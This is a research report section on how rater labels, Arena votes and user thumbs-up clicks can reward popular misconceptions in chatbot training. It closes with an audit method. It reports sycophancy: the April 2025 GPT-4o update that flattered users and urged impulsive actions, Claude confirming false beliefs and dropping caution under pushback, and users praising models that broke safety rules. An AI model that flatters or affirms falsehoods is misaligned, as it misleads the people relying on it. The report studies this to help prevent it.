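The same people can also give different labels when only the question format changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 participants from a graduate computer science course score answers one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between the same answers in pairs. A participant's two verdicts matched in 60% of cases, while two different people choosing between the same pair agreed 59% of the time. The participant's preference reversed between formats in about 12% of cases, and the rest involved a tie in one format.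 A developer should be wary of combining misconception labels from the two formats as if they measured the same thing.

### Search access and cited evidence

The most direct way to get raters to look things up more often would be to give them a search box and time to use it. The closest experiments don't measure the effect of this. Sharma and colleagues gave none of their crowdworkers internet access, so they couldn't compare raters who had it with raters who didn't.

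The formula predicts a large effect if raters use the tool. In the first section's table, for a misconception that half the pool believes, the false answer's win rate falls from 51% to 34% as the look-up rate rises from 20% to 50%. A developer could test this by giving a random half of the raters a search box and paid time to use it. About 125 judgments in each half, each from a different person, would give an 80% chance of detecting a change that large.

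Current rules can make checking harder. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI tools, and the reviewers who audit them cannot use even Grammarly or AI translation. Mercor said it hires experts for their judgment and removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. These bans keep the labels human, but they take away what may be the fastest way to check a claim. Developers should therefore tell raters that ordinary searches are allowed, and say whether that includes the AI summaries at the top of search results.

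Putting evidence inside the task would save raters time. If a linked source cut each check from a minute to 20 seconds, a rater with three minutes left after reading could check nine of the 20 claims instead of three. The rater would still have to open the links, because sources can be misrepresented, as Google warns.

The closest measurement to the effect of a citation comes from the Bangalore study, where explanations cut the customary advice's share from about 55% to 25%. In the formula, raising the look-up rate from zero to 60% produces an equally large change. But the chatbot gave reasons instead of sources, so the study didn't measure the effect of citations themselves.

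### A "cannot judge" button

An "I don't know" button would mainly affect raters who are undecided about a claim, but that effect could be large. In one poll, 48% of parents said they didn't know enough to say whether the MMR claim was true. Raters chose "none" 20% of the time when Dsouza and Kovatchev offered it in paired comparisons. But "neither answer is better" doesn't mean the same as "I don't know which is true", so a labelling tool should offer both.

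If undecided raters who don't check all press the button, their random guesses disappear from the data, which pushes the result further from 50% in whichever direction it already leaned. The table shows the effect for three claims, with the usual assumptions about checking in the first two rows and no checking in the third.

| Claim | Believe / undecided | False answer preferred, forced choice | With the button |
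|---|---|---|---|
| Raw milk is healthier, Japan | 14% / 52% | 33% | 21% |
| Higher interest rates raise inflation, Australia | 59% / 14% | 54% | 54% |
| A claim with the same shares as price gouging, no checking | 32% / 60% | 62% | 80% |

The button helps most in Japan, where many people are undecided about raw milk and more reject the myth than believe it. It would also remove about 42% of the labels, so the developer would need to collect roughly 1.7 times as many judgments for the same number of labels. In Australia it makes no visible difference. In the third row it makes the data much worse, because believers outnumber people who know the claim is false by four to one.

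Raters also need a reason to choose "don't know". If they earn a dollar for guessing and nothing for abstaining, most will guess. A developer could copy the scheme that Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested on partisans, which paid a bonus for a correct answer and a smaller amount for "don't know".

Whether raters abstain depends on how much they are paid to do so. If a correct answer earns a one-dollar bonus, guessing between two answers earns 50 cents on average, so an undecided rater does better by taking 60 cents to abstain. Raters who are 80% sure expect to earn 80 cents and will still answer, even if they are sure of a myth. The scheme needs pairs whose right answer the developer already knows, so it suits a small set of test pairs mixed into the ordinary work.

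## Votes on public chatbot leaderboards

People who vote on public chatbot leaderboards choose their own questions and get almost no instructions, whereas paid raters follow instructions and may have their work reviewed. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. Its votes rank chatbots, and developers also use them to learn which answers people like, so a vote can reward a false belief in much the same way as a paid rater's label.

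### How Arena collects a vote

A visitor types a prompt, and Arena shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote straight away. They can pick either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. Arena then reveals the models' names. Voters are unpaid but get free use of leading chatbots in return.

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in September 2026, asks people to vote for the response they prefer, and its *How It Works* asks which answer "best fits your needs". Neither mentions accuracy. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explained that it is hard to hold so many people to one grading rubric, so it asked them only which of two answers was better.

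A voter who picks a friendly but false answer has followed the instructions. In Coyne's terms, Arena treats voters as an authority on what they like. That is reasonable for a popularity ranking, but a developer who trains a chatbot on the same votes also treats voters as an authority on facts.

### Who votes

Arena claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries in January 2026 (LMArena, 2026) and more than 10 million by June, with 82 million votes in total. Its *FAQ* describes them as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. These sources don't give voters' ages, education or politics, so an auditor can't adjust survey figures to match Arena's voters as we did for paid pools.

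Arena spreads its votes over far more people than a paid project does. Chiang and colleagues compared Arena's data with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which 143 people supplied about 339,000 conversations, or roughly 2,400 each. Arena's 90,000 users had supplied fewer than three each. In a later set of 1.26 million votes, the most active 1% of voters cast 22%, though that 1% is still several thousand people. The odd beliefs of a few individuals therefore matter much less on Arena than in a small paid team, but any belief the whole crowd shares still affects the votes.

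Self-selection also affects which questions people judge. Companies that hire raters usually choose the prompts, whereas Arena voters choose their own, sometimes on subjects they know well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert in Italian comics who kept testing a chatbot until it made something up. A voter like this is a better judge of the answers than a contractor without medical training who has to rate one about cardiology.

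Other people ask because they don't know. Suppose that 80% of the people who ask about a myth have no opinion on it and 10% believe it. Under the usual assumptions about checking, the formula gives 41% for the false answer. The correction wins, but the false answer could catch up if it were presented modestly better. The wording of the prompt also matters, because someone who asks whether antibiotics help with a cold may be undecided, while someone who asks which antibiotic to take has already assumed that they do. For prompts that assume the myth, the estimate in the first section was 77% for the false answer.

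Arena voters can also decline to choose. In the log of 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, voters declared a tie 18.7% of the time and rated both answers bad 17.0% of the time. Others presumably left without voting. If most of these people were undecided, this has the same effect as the "cannot judge" button in the previous section.

### How votes reach a model's training

Votes can influence models most directly when developers train on them. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its votes combined with explicit quality criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, moved to second place on Arena's live leaderboard as a result. Images rarely make factual claims, so this shows that the votes work as training data, but not that they reward false beliefs. For text, Arena publishes public datasets of prompts and votes, and it tells visitors that it shares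 some of their feedback with developers. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. None of these sources gives the share of a current chatbot's training data that comes from Arena.

Votes can also influence a chatbot without entering its training data. Companies test unreleased models on Arena under codenames and can release the version that does best. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to research Willison describes, Meta privately tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release.

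Choosing the most popular of 27 versions works like keeping the highest-scoring of several replies, which Shapira and colleagues found can increase agreement with users' mistakes. The effect on any single myth is probably tiny, because few prompts mention it. A general habit of agreeing with users would come up in far more battles, so voters could reward it much more often.

Arena has a commercial interest in the quality of its votes. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it competes "for the same dollar" as Surge, Mercor and Scale AI, which supply human raters (The Next Web, 2026).

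### How often voters miss errors

Two experts judged 160 random Arena battles again for *Chatbot Arena* (2024) and agreed with the original voter 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the models. They agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. In one matchup, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, but they didn't sort those errors by type.

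One of the two models in that check was always GPT-4-Turbo, which was much stronger than its opponents, so the better answer may often have been obvious. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers chatbots that search the web, found 68% agreement between three experts and the voters on 100 battles, excluding ties. The researchers say they don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

Surge AI was much more critical of Arena votes, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 it reviewed. Surge sells human ratings, so it benefits when developers trust free votes less. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the other checks. If each review was a choice between two answers, random votes would have disagreed with Surge about half the time. So either these voters did no better than chance, or the sample contained many ties and close calls, on which reasonable people disagree.

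Surge gives two examples of votes that it considers wrong:

- A voter preferred an answer that placed one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City. She says it when she arrives in Oz.
- A voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one 117.

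Both answers were wrong, and a voter could have discovered this within a minute. But neither answer counts as a popular belief in the sense used here, because Surge cites no evidence that many people believe it, and the voter in the pan example may never have thought about the question.

Surge also claims that voters skim for two seconds and then click, but it offers no measurement for this, and a smaller arena suggests that it's an exaggeration. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran for four days at a research conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and excluded browsers that mostly failed this test. About 77% of ordinary votes passed. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. But people at an AI conference may be unusually careful, and an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a false claim.

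*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked the facts in 50 conversations from a preference dataset. Only 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors.

### Arena's own fact-checking project

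In July 2026 Arena introduced a version of its leaderboard that takes accuracy into account. It works in five steps:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles, so far about 130,000 from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from its search leaderboard.
2. It splits each answer into individual claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to verify online. The US president's age qualifies, but the quality of his work doesn't.
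3. Search agents, which are AI programs that look for evidence on the web, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena then corrects these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.
4. It averages the probabilities within each answer and compares the two averages. A wider gap counts as a stronger win for the more accurate answer.
5. It fits one rating per model to the votes and the accuracy results together, giving accuracy a weight of 25%.

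In symbols, if p is an answer's average probability of being true, the accuracy result for answer A against answer B is

σ((p(A) − p(B)) / T)

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. Arena sets T so that these results vary as much as the votes do. The ratings then minimise, apart from a small correction term,

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the accuracy results

with w = 0.25. At w = 0 the ranking would rest on votes alone, and at w = 1 on accuracy alone.

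When only one answer makes checkable claims, Arena scores the battle as a tie if those claims are mostly true and as a loss for that answer if they are false. So a chatbot that avoids a question about a vaccine myth beats one that repeats the myth and ties with one that corrects it. The votes are supposed to penalise the evasion.

The agents have checked more than 2 million claims. In 76% of text battles, at least one answer contained a checkable claim. Text answers averaged five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were spread at random, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the true share is likely lower, but voters still have many chances to reward an error.

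Arena reports a weak positive correlation between models' popularity scores and their accuracy scores, but not how often the more accurate answer wins the vote. The correlation compares whole models, so we can't turn it into a win rate for individual answers.

The new weight changes the standing of some companies' models. Scores for most of the top models fall as accuracy counts for more:

| Models | Change in score as the weight on accuracy rises |
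|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok | Rise or stay flat |
| Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini | Fall or stay flat |
| Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 | Fall heavily |
| Most open-source models | Fall |

OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models had steadily improved in accuracy while becoming more popular. Among Google's models, the older Gemini 2.5 versions were still the most accurate.

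The project is a flawed measure of misconceptions because it treats a popular myth the same as a wrong date. It also averages over claims, so a longer answer can dilute a myth. An answer that repeats the antibiotics myth alongside four true claims averages about 0.8, while one with nine true claims averages 0.9. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic" and says it judges claims against credible sources on the internet, so the checking could have the same problem as raters who relied on the CDC's page.

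The accuracy setting is also off by default. It changes how Arena scores models but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes gets no correction.

### Bold text and length

Presentation is also associated with winning votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. They adjusted for which model wrote each answer and for other features of its style. An answer that exceeded its rival by one standard deviation had 11% higher odds of winning for bold text, 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. The standard deviations are those of the differences between paired answers.

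These advantages are small, but together they add about 0.34 to an answer's log-odds. In the earlier example of voters who mostly had no opinion, having all three would raise the false answer's win rate from 41% to 49%. The association with bold text also varied by subject. In an analysis of formatting alone, bold was associated with 64% higher odds on politics, 36% on health and 17% on business and economics. In the first section's worked example, the false answer wins 31% of the time, and applying these figures would raise that to 42%, 38% and 34% respectively. The estimates for individual subjects are uncertain, so their order may not hold.

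Heavy use of bold was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one prompt, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of each chatbot, but people choose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Adjusting for style can greatly change a model's rank. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on the live Compar:IA leaderboard without the site's style adjustment and first with it. Mistral Medium 2508 dropped from second to 28th.

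The evidence doesn't show that the ranking adjusted for formatting is more accurate than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes, and the adjusted ranking matched none of them better than the raw ranking did. This may be because better models also organise their answers better. They didn't check whether the answers were true, so the study can't show that bold text helps a falsehood beat a correction. Testing that would require varying the formatting at random while keeping the content the same.

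### Voters who became harder to please

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied the 1.26 million Arena votes mentioned earlier, which compared pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all 14 pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

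The trend held when the researchers used network addresses to follow the same voters over time. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Harder prompts and changes to the website didn't explain the trend. Voters probably became harsher because they had got used to better chatbots.

But voters didn't get noticeably better at choosing between two answers. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66% of the time, with no trend over the year. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters had raised their standards or were reading more closely. If voters had been checking more facts, the stronger model might have gained votes. The lack of a trend is only weak evidence that they weren't, because "stronger" here means more popular in earlier and later votes, and popularity is only weakly related to accuracy.

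Developers would normally drop "both are bad" votes when making preference pairs, which could also distort the results for misconceptions. In the first section's example, where a quarter of voters believe a myth and a quarter have no opinion, the false answer wins 38% of the time if nobody checks. If the correction is curt and a fifth of the people who know the truth reject both answers, dropping their votes raises the false answer's share of the remaining votes to 42%. This effect could grow as voters become harder to please, so an auditor should record when people voted and how many called both answers bad.

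### Unchecked mistakes and shared misconceptions

Arena votes reward some false answers, and voters can choose a false answer for two reasons. Some have no particular belief about the claim and, without checking it, pick the wrong answer because it looks better. They might have chosen the correct answer if it had looked better. Others already believe the false claim and tend to choose the answer that repeats it, even when both answers are equally well written.

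The remedies also differ. Search access, more time or an automatic check like Arena's could catch the cake pan error. Some of these would also help with a popular myth, but only if the raters who believe it use them. Collecting more votes would average out mistakes that favour no particular answer, but when raters share a false belief, more votes only make the reward model's wrong preference more certain.

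*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* mentions "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources repeat. A voter who has never heard one may look it up and find it confirmed.

So far, the evidence is mainly of voters rewarding mistakes they didn't check. Neither of Surge's examples is known to be a popular belief, and Arena's accuracy scores combine myths with every other kind of error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied whether Arena voters reward agreement with users' false claims (see the section after next). That is closer to this report's question, though agreement can also win votes because it is pleasant.

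Arena's design makes shared beliefs hard to detect. Usually one person votes on each pair of answers, and LMArena says about 70% of each month's prompts are new. An auditor therefore has to collect votes on answers about the same claim from many prompts. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, had five people judge each pair, so they could see how a group divided.

Arena's audited battles could provide a direct test of whether voters favor false claims they already believe. An auditor would use polls to note whether many people believe each false claim, then compare battles involving popular falsehoods with battles involving obscure ones, matched for length and formatting. The popular falsehoods should win more often if voters' beliefs matter, and about equally often if voters only fail to check. About 350 battles in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in win rate from 30% to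 40%. None of the studies described here has made that comparison, so the formula's prediction that very popular myths win on Arena remains untested.

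## Thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with their answers, and developers can use the clicks in training. Like an Arena voter, the person who clicks wrote the question and may have built a false belief into it. But an Arena voter sees two answers, and has a reason to wonder which is right if they contradict each other. A ChatGPT user usually sees only one, so they don't get this reason to doubt a claim.

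Users who have no opinion on raw milk have to pick a side when they compare two answers. When they see only one answer, they will probably give it a thumbs-up if it reads well, whether it repeats the myth or corrects it, so their clicks don't favour either. The result then depends on whether people who believe the myth outnumber people who know it is false.

A click also covers more than one claim. In Anthropic's feedback data, for example, each rating applies to a whole conversation. If a user gets a good meal plan that includes a false remark about raw milk, their thumbs-up rewards the remark along with the plan.

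Finally, clicking is voluntary, whereas paid raters have to judge every task. Most answers presumably get no click, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports the share in the publications described below.

### Why believers can be over-represented

The people who click on answers about a myth have passed through two filters, because they chose to ask about it and then chose to rate the answer. If b is the belief share in the public, believers are a times as likely as other people to ask, and those who ask are k times as likely to click, then

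odds of belief among people who click = b / (1 − b) × a × k

Suppose 25% of the public believes a myth, so there is one believer for every three other people. If believers are three times as likely as the others to ask about it, and no more likely to click, they make up 50% of the people who click. If they are also twice as likely to click, they make up 67%. For a myth that 10% of people believe, believers would have to be nine times as likely overall to ask and then click to make up 50%.

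A factor of three is plausible for health, since Edelman found that believers let AI influence their health decisions about 3.5 times as often as non-believers. But that figure measures reliance on AI in general, not who asks about a particular claim. People who are certain that raw milk is healthier may see no reason to ask about it. In that case, a could be below one, and most of the people asking would be undecided.

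The next table shows how much the mix of users can matter if users give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that contradict them, while undecided users give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers, whichever side the answer takes. These rates are guesses.

| Who clicks | Believe / undecided / know it is false | Thumbs-up for the myth | Thumbs-up for the correction | Myth's lead in log-odds |
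|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the public | 25% / 25% / 50% | 73% | 80% | −0.42 |
| Believers three times as likely to ask | 50% / 17% / 33% | 78% | 73% | +0.27 |

If a model started out giving both answers equally often and was then trained on these clicks alone, it would give the myth 11% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. This assumes that the score is the log-odds and that the training strength is the β = 5 used earlier.

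Developers train on clicks together with other signals. In the first section's worked example, paid raters put the false answer 0.80 behind. If the two signals use the same scale, clicks that put it 0.27 ahead would need about 75% of the total weight to outweigh the paid raters. But where paid raters split evenly, as the formula predicts for Indian raters on raw milk, even a small weight on clicks would determine which answer the model learns.

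### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it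 sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

OpenAI hedged this account, which covers several changes made together, and did not report what the model would have done without the new signal. Clicks may also have influenced earlier models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post published a few days earlier, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how the company normally shapes its models, and says that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

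OpenAI had three kinds of warning system that could have caught the problem:

- **Tests on fixed datasets.** These generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI ran before launch tracked sycophancy.
- **Trials with a small number of users.** The users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was checking a model trained partly on clicks by looking partly at clicks. In the table above, a trial like this would score a model that repeats the myth five points higher than one that corrects it.
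- **Hands-on checks by expert testers.** Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more worried about its tone. OpenAI launched the update despite their doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

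Neither post mentions a popular misconception, so the episode is direct evidence only about flattery and emotional validation. A model that has learned to agree will probably also agree with someone who writes that they need antibiotics for a cold, but OpenAI published no test of that.

### How users rated answers that could distort their beliefs

Anthropic's data come closer to factual beliefs. For Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude Opus 4.5 sorted conversations between users and Claude by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Mrinank Sharma, the first author, also led the 2023 experiment with 266 misconceptions. The scale for beliefs has four levels:

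1. **None:** Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
2. **Mild:** Claude flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass, such as a mistaken statistic.
3. **Moderate:** Claude validates questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions or gives biased information.
4. **Severe:** Claude confirms delusional beliefs or provides invented information.

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient test when the scale has only four levels.

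Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 were severe on this scale. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 245 were moderate and about 1 in 60 were mild.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than that, and so did those with the potential to distort values or actions. The paper shows these rates only in a chart, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

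The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Thumbs-up rates fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment because of Claude, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

This is the most relevant finding for misconceptions, but the researchers' method of selecting cases probably exaggerates the difference in ratings. They identified people who had sent a message against their better judgment mainly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret something tend to rate it badly. One sign that someone had adopted a false belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a thumbs-up. Neither group includes users who later discovered the error and never came back.

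Many of the conversations also had nothing to do with popular myths. The most common subject of possible distortion was other people's thoughts or feelings, such as whether an ex-partner still cared. Some of the severe cases involved beliefs about being persecuted or being divine. One group of conversations was about medical claims, including vaccine safety, HIV denial and alternative medicine, and in these Claude dropped its caution after users pushed back. But the paper gives no separate rating for that group. It also leaves mild cases out of the comparison, and some everyday misconceptions would probably count as mild.

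The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a correction. Users might like these conversations because they are long, personal and warm. Anthropic could test this by searching its existing logs for questions that involve a refuted claim, then comparing the ratings of answers that affirmed the claim with the ratings of answers that corrected it. Reliably detecting a gap as large as the one in the table above (78% versus 73%) would take about 1,150 rated answers of each kind.

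### Training on what users write back

Users also give feedback in words, by praising an answer, asking again or pointing out a mistake. In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to find such remarks in chat logs. They then trained models toward answers users praised and away from those they criticised.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that this approach can make a model worse, partly because of who gave the praise. In logs of people testing chatbots for a leaderboard, many of the praised answers went to users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it did. They praised the model for giving them what they wanted, and someone who holds a false belief can give a thumbs-up for the same reason.

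Praise was rare, and feedback was hard to detect automatically. In fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the remarks that human readers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the remarks it flagged were not feedback.

Liu and colleagues therefore ignored praise and had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer using the user's complaint, then trained a model on the results. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. A reward model scored the rewritten answers above answers the stronger model had written from scratch 19% of the time, and 48% of the time when it was also given the user's complaint.

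Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the automatic judges are at fault. They asked two models to improve the answers in 1,000 real cases where users had complained, both with and without seeing the complaint. The table shows how often each model fixed the problem. For cases where only the answer written with the complaint fixed it, the table also shows how often an AI judge preferred that answer.

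| Model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

These large gains suggest that users often have information the model lacks. But another AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations it agreed with human reviewers only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

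Misconceptions pose a more serious problem because the test counts a complaint as resolved when the new answer does what the complaint asks. If a user writes "no, antibiotics do work on flu", a new answer that agrees would pass.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they planted errors in good answers and had a model write the user's complaint. In one example, they changed a sentence saying that inflation forced a central bank to raise interest rates so that it said higher rates caused the inflation. The simulated user always objects to the planted error. But 59% of people in the Australian survey thought higher rates cause inflation, so many real users would have accepted the altered sentence, and some would have complained about the original.

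The researchers filtered the real complaints, keeping only those that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. This removes personal requests, such as one for a vegan version of a recipe. It could also remove some mistaken corrections, but they did not test whether it does.

### What users know that paid raters don't

One advantage of clicks from ordinary users is their volume. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand clicked once a week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 clicks a week, more than the roughly 339,000 conversations in HH-RLHF. Users also rate answers to their own requests, whereas many paid raters judge prompts written for the rating task. A user knows whether an answer solved their problem, and OpenAI still calls the signal useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

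Users can also find out later that an answer was wrong, which a paid rater with three minutes can't. This helps more when the error is easy to notice. Users learn within minutes that code doesn't work, and the same afternoon that a cake recipe was wrong for their pan. But antibiotics usually seem to work on a cold because it clears up anyway, and people can't tell from their own shopping who bore the cost of a tariff.

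OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction should help with flattery, which people may come to resent, but it might reinforce some health myths. If users were asked a week later whether advice for a cold had worked, those who had recovered would say yes, even if the advice had made no difference.

Even when users later discover an error, the developer may never learn of it, because users rarely have a reason to reopen an old conversation and change their rating. Written feedback is more useful than a thumbs-down because a reviewer can check a comment such as "The pan overflowed." A thumbs-down includes no reason and could equally come from a user who holds the false belief and disliked being corrected.

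### Safeguards and what is known about them

The best-measured safeguard concerns personal advice. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Willison (2026) quotes 38% for spirituality from the same research, and says the classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position and keep its praise in proportion. Anthropic then wrote artificial training conversations based on the situations in which Claude was most likely to give in. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The models presumably differ in other ways too, so the new data may not explain the whole drop.

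A broader preference model seems to help less. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, some of them about conspiracy theories or the denial of established science. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. The chosen answers supported the distortion about as often as the 32 answers did on average. Raw clicks seem to favour distortion, whereas the reward model neither favoured nor discouraged it.

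| Safeguard | Developer or researchers | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Other reward signals that outweigh clicks | OpenAI | OpenAI believes that weakening them contributed to the April 2025 episode, but gives no figures |
| Sycophancy tests before launch, with power to block it | OpenAI | No results in its 2025 posts |
| More weight on long-term satisfaction | OpenAI | No results in its 2025 posts |
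| Artificial training conversations | Anthropic | Sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between two models |
| Reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | Anthropic | No clear reduction on 360 artificial prompts |
| Keeping only complaints that apply to everyone | Don-Yehiya and colleagues | A human reviewer agreed with 86% of 165 decisions, but nobody tested it on myths |

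None of these measurements isolates popular misconceptions. To avoid rewarding them, a developer could follow Coyne's distinction between the roles that raters play. Users know best whether an answer was clear, useful or too long, so their clicks could influence those qualities. When a conversation centers on a claim that the evidence refutes, the developer could leave the click out of the reward and have someone check the answer against a source.

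## Auditing a preference dataset for rewarded misconceptions

A developer can measure how often an existing preference dataset rewards popular myths by collecting its misconception pairs and calculating how often raters chose the false answer. Most of the effort goes into finding and labeling those pairs, because they are rare and small labeling errors can badly distort the result.

### The procedure

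1. Build a list of misconceptions. For each one, record the exact wording, a dated copy of the evidence against it, and the best survey figures for the belief share and undecided share among people like the raters. One entry might be "antibiotics cure colds and flu", with the WHO survey in which two-thirds of people believed it. Leave out claims that specialists still dispute.
2. Find the prompts where each claim comes up. Search for keywords such as "antibiotic", "flu" and "sore throat", then have a language model discard the irrelevant hits. Search the answers too, because a myth can appear in reply to a question that didn't mention it. Note whether the user stated the myth, asked about it neutrally or did neither.
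3. Mark each answer as affirming, correcting or silent. If a user asks what to take for a cold, an answer that recommends antibiotics affirms the myth, one that explains why they won't help corrects it, and one that only suggests rest and fluids is silent. The people who mark the answers may believe the myth themselves, so give them the source. Don't show them which answer the rater chose.
4. Keep the misconception pairs. Count pairs with one affirming and one silent answer separately, since the silent answer gives the rater no reason to doubt the other. Also count the pairs in which both answers affirm the myth. They teach a reward model nothing about it, but they matter if the developer also trains the chatbot to imitate chosen answers.
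5. Divide the number of misconception pairs in which the rater chose the false answer by the total number of misconception pairs.
6. Compare this rate with the formula's prediction for the same claims and the same kind of raters.

### How many pairs an audit needs

To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If raters choose the false answer 10% of the time, 864 pairs are enough to measure that rate to within 2 percentage points. Rates closer to 50% need more pairs.

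| True rate | Pairs for ±2 points | Pairs for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 138 |
| 31% | 2,054 | 329 |
| 50% | 2,401 | 384 |

Few datasets will contain 864 misconception pairs about one myth. HH-RLHF's 339,000 conversations make up about 169,000 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 touches on antibiotics and colds, that gives about 17 pairs. If the two answers differ on the claim in 30% of those, the auditor has about five misconception pairs. Reaching 864 would take more than 160 equally common myths, so an audit of existing data will usually have to pool many claims and report one rate for each group.

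The table also assumes that every pair comes from a different rater. When each rater supplies k of the pairs, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's labels are, from 0 (no more alike than two strangers' labels) to 1 (identical). With ten pairs per rater and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 864 pairs become about 3,200. An auditor can't apply this correction without rater IDs, which is a good reason to ask a vendor for them.

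### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

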